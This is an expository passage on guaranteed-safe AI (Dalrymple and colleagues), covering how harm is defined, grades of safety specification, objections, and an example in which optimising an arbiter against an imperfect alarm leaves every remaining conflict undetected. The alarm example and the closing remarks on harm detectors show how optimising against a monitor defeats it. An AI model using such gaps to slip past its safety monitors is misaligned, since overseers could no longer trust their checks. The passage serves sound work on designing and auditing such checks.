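*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses what it would take to define "harmful" for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. For example, a normal dose of a medicine may help one person and injure another who has an allergy. We could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then we need a reliable way to identify its beliefs. In borderline cases, people also disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

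A common solution is to use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as whether an answer names a dangerous chemical. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may match our judgments in normal use but stop matching them once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Defining a vague term precisely can also change the requirement. Traffic law expects drivers to take "reasonable care". Researchers at the driving technology company Mobileye replaced this with five rules and a mathematical definition of safe distance. According to Sogokon and colleagues, critics objected that the rules focus on keeping the car from *causing* accidents instead of on avoiding accidents altogether.

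### Grades of safety specification

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This needs a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification in that model. They use "safety" in its broad sense, and they allow specifications in PCTL as well as hyperproperties. They grade specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

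| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification in parts, which AI writes and humans check |
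| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything humans might want in every context |

The arbiter's formulas and Agent-C's rules are at level 3. G ¬harm would be at level 4 if the truth value of "harm" came from a neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues think safety can often be defined to suit a specialised system's setting. A medical research system, for instance, could have a limit on how dangerous the molecules it identifies may be. General-purpose assistants may need broad definitions of harm. Their near-term examples are therefore narrow, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials or a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens. One of their more ambitious examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which still leaves the difficult task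 of defining harm.

### Objections to guaranteed safety

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate specification for a general-purpose system. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. They also expect AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases on which two candidates differ. Their first point is fair, but a wrong definition probably does more damage to a proof than to a test, because someone reading test transcripts may notice a harm that the specification omits, while a verifier only checks whether the system satisfies the formula. The PICK tool shows that distinguishing cases help people choose between short LTL formulas, but that is a much simpler task than defining harm.

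Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a requirement proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. As with the small risk of a double grant at every step, this bound approaches zero as n grows, so the guarantee may be useful only for short periods.

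Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people can't inspect. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy for interpretability, and suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them. For a chatbot, though, a wide range would include people who misuse almost any advice, so the proof would fail even for harmless answers.

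Critics also object that guarantees look feasible only for narrow systems, while the argument that guarantees are necessary relies on more general ones. Dalrymple and colleagues say that narrow applications have near-term value and create incentives for further work. That is a good reason to build them, but a secure DNA synthesizer is little evidence that a level 6 specification is possible for an assistant.

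### A proof about an imperfect alarm

Even a well-defined proposition needs something that detects when it is true. Suppose the arbiter has an alarm for conflicts, which occur when both agents can write to the database at once. In a trial with 1,000 conflicts, the alarm misses 50. In all 50, the database briefly keeps accepting one agent's writes after the arbiter has given the grant to the other. The alarm checks only the arbiter's messages, so it never detects this kind of conflict.

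The designer now corrects the arbiter until a model checker proves G ¬alarm. The corrections remove every kind of conflict that the alarm can detect, but the slow database still causes the kinds it can't. Both agents can therefore still write at once even though the proof is correct, and the alarm, which used to miss 5% of conflicts, now misses all of them.

The result would be different if the misses were random, with each conflict having an independent 5% chance of escaping the alarm. If the model represented this correctly, a proof that the alarm can never sound would also rule out conflicts, since any possible conflict could set it off. A log with no alarms would be weaker evidence, because a single conflict would escape 1 time in 20, although three would all escape only 1 time in 8,000. The designer therefore needs to know which conflicts the alarm misses as well as how many.

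Several kinds of evidence could close the gap:

- A proof of G(conflict → alarm). Together with G ¬alarm, it implies G ¬conflict. It needs a definition of conflict that doesn't depend on the alarm, such as the database's own record of who may write. The attempt would fail here and reveal the slow database. The designer could then make the alarm more cautious by counting a grant as active until the database confirms that it rejects that agent's writes. This would cause some false alarms.
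- An inspection of silent runs. If 299 randomly chosen runs of the *corrected* arbiter contain no conflict according to the database's record, fewer than 1% of its silent runs contain one, with 95% confidence. The 5% from the trial can't replace this check, because it came from a different mix of conflicts.
- A second alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention redundant detectors, such as several models that look for malicious inputs. But like two sensors that share a power supply, two alarms that read the same messages from the arbiter would fail together, so the second alarm needs another source of information, such as the database.

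Harm has no equivalent of the database's record. Evaluators can ask people to judge a random sample of the conversations that a harm detector did not flag, and use the results to estimate an upper bound on how often those people would object. But the judges see only the conversation, so they can miss harm that bad advice causes weeks later.
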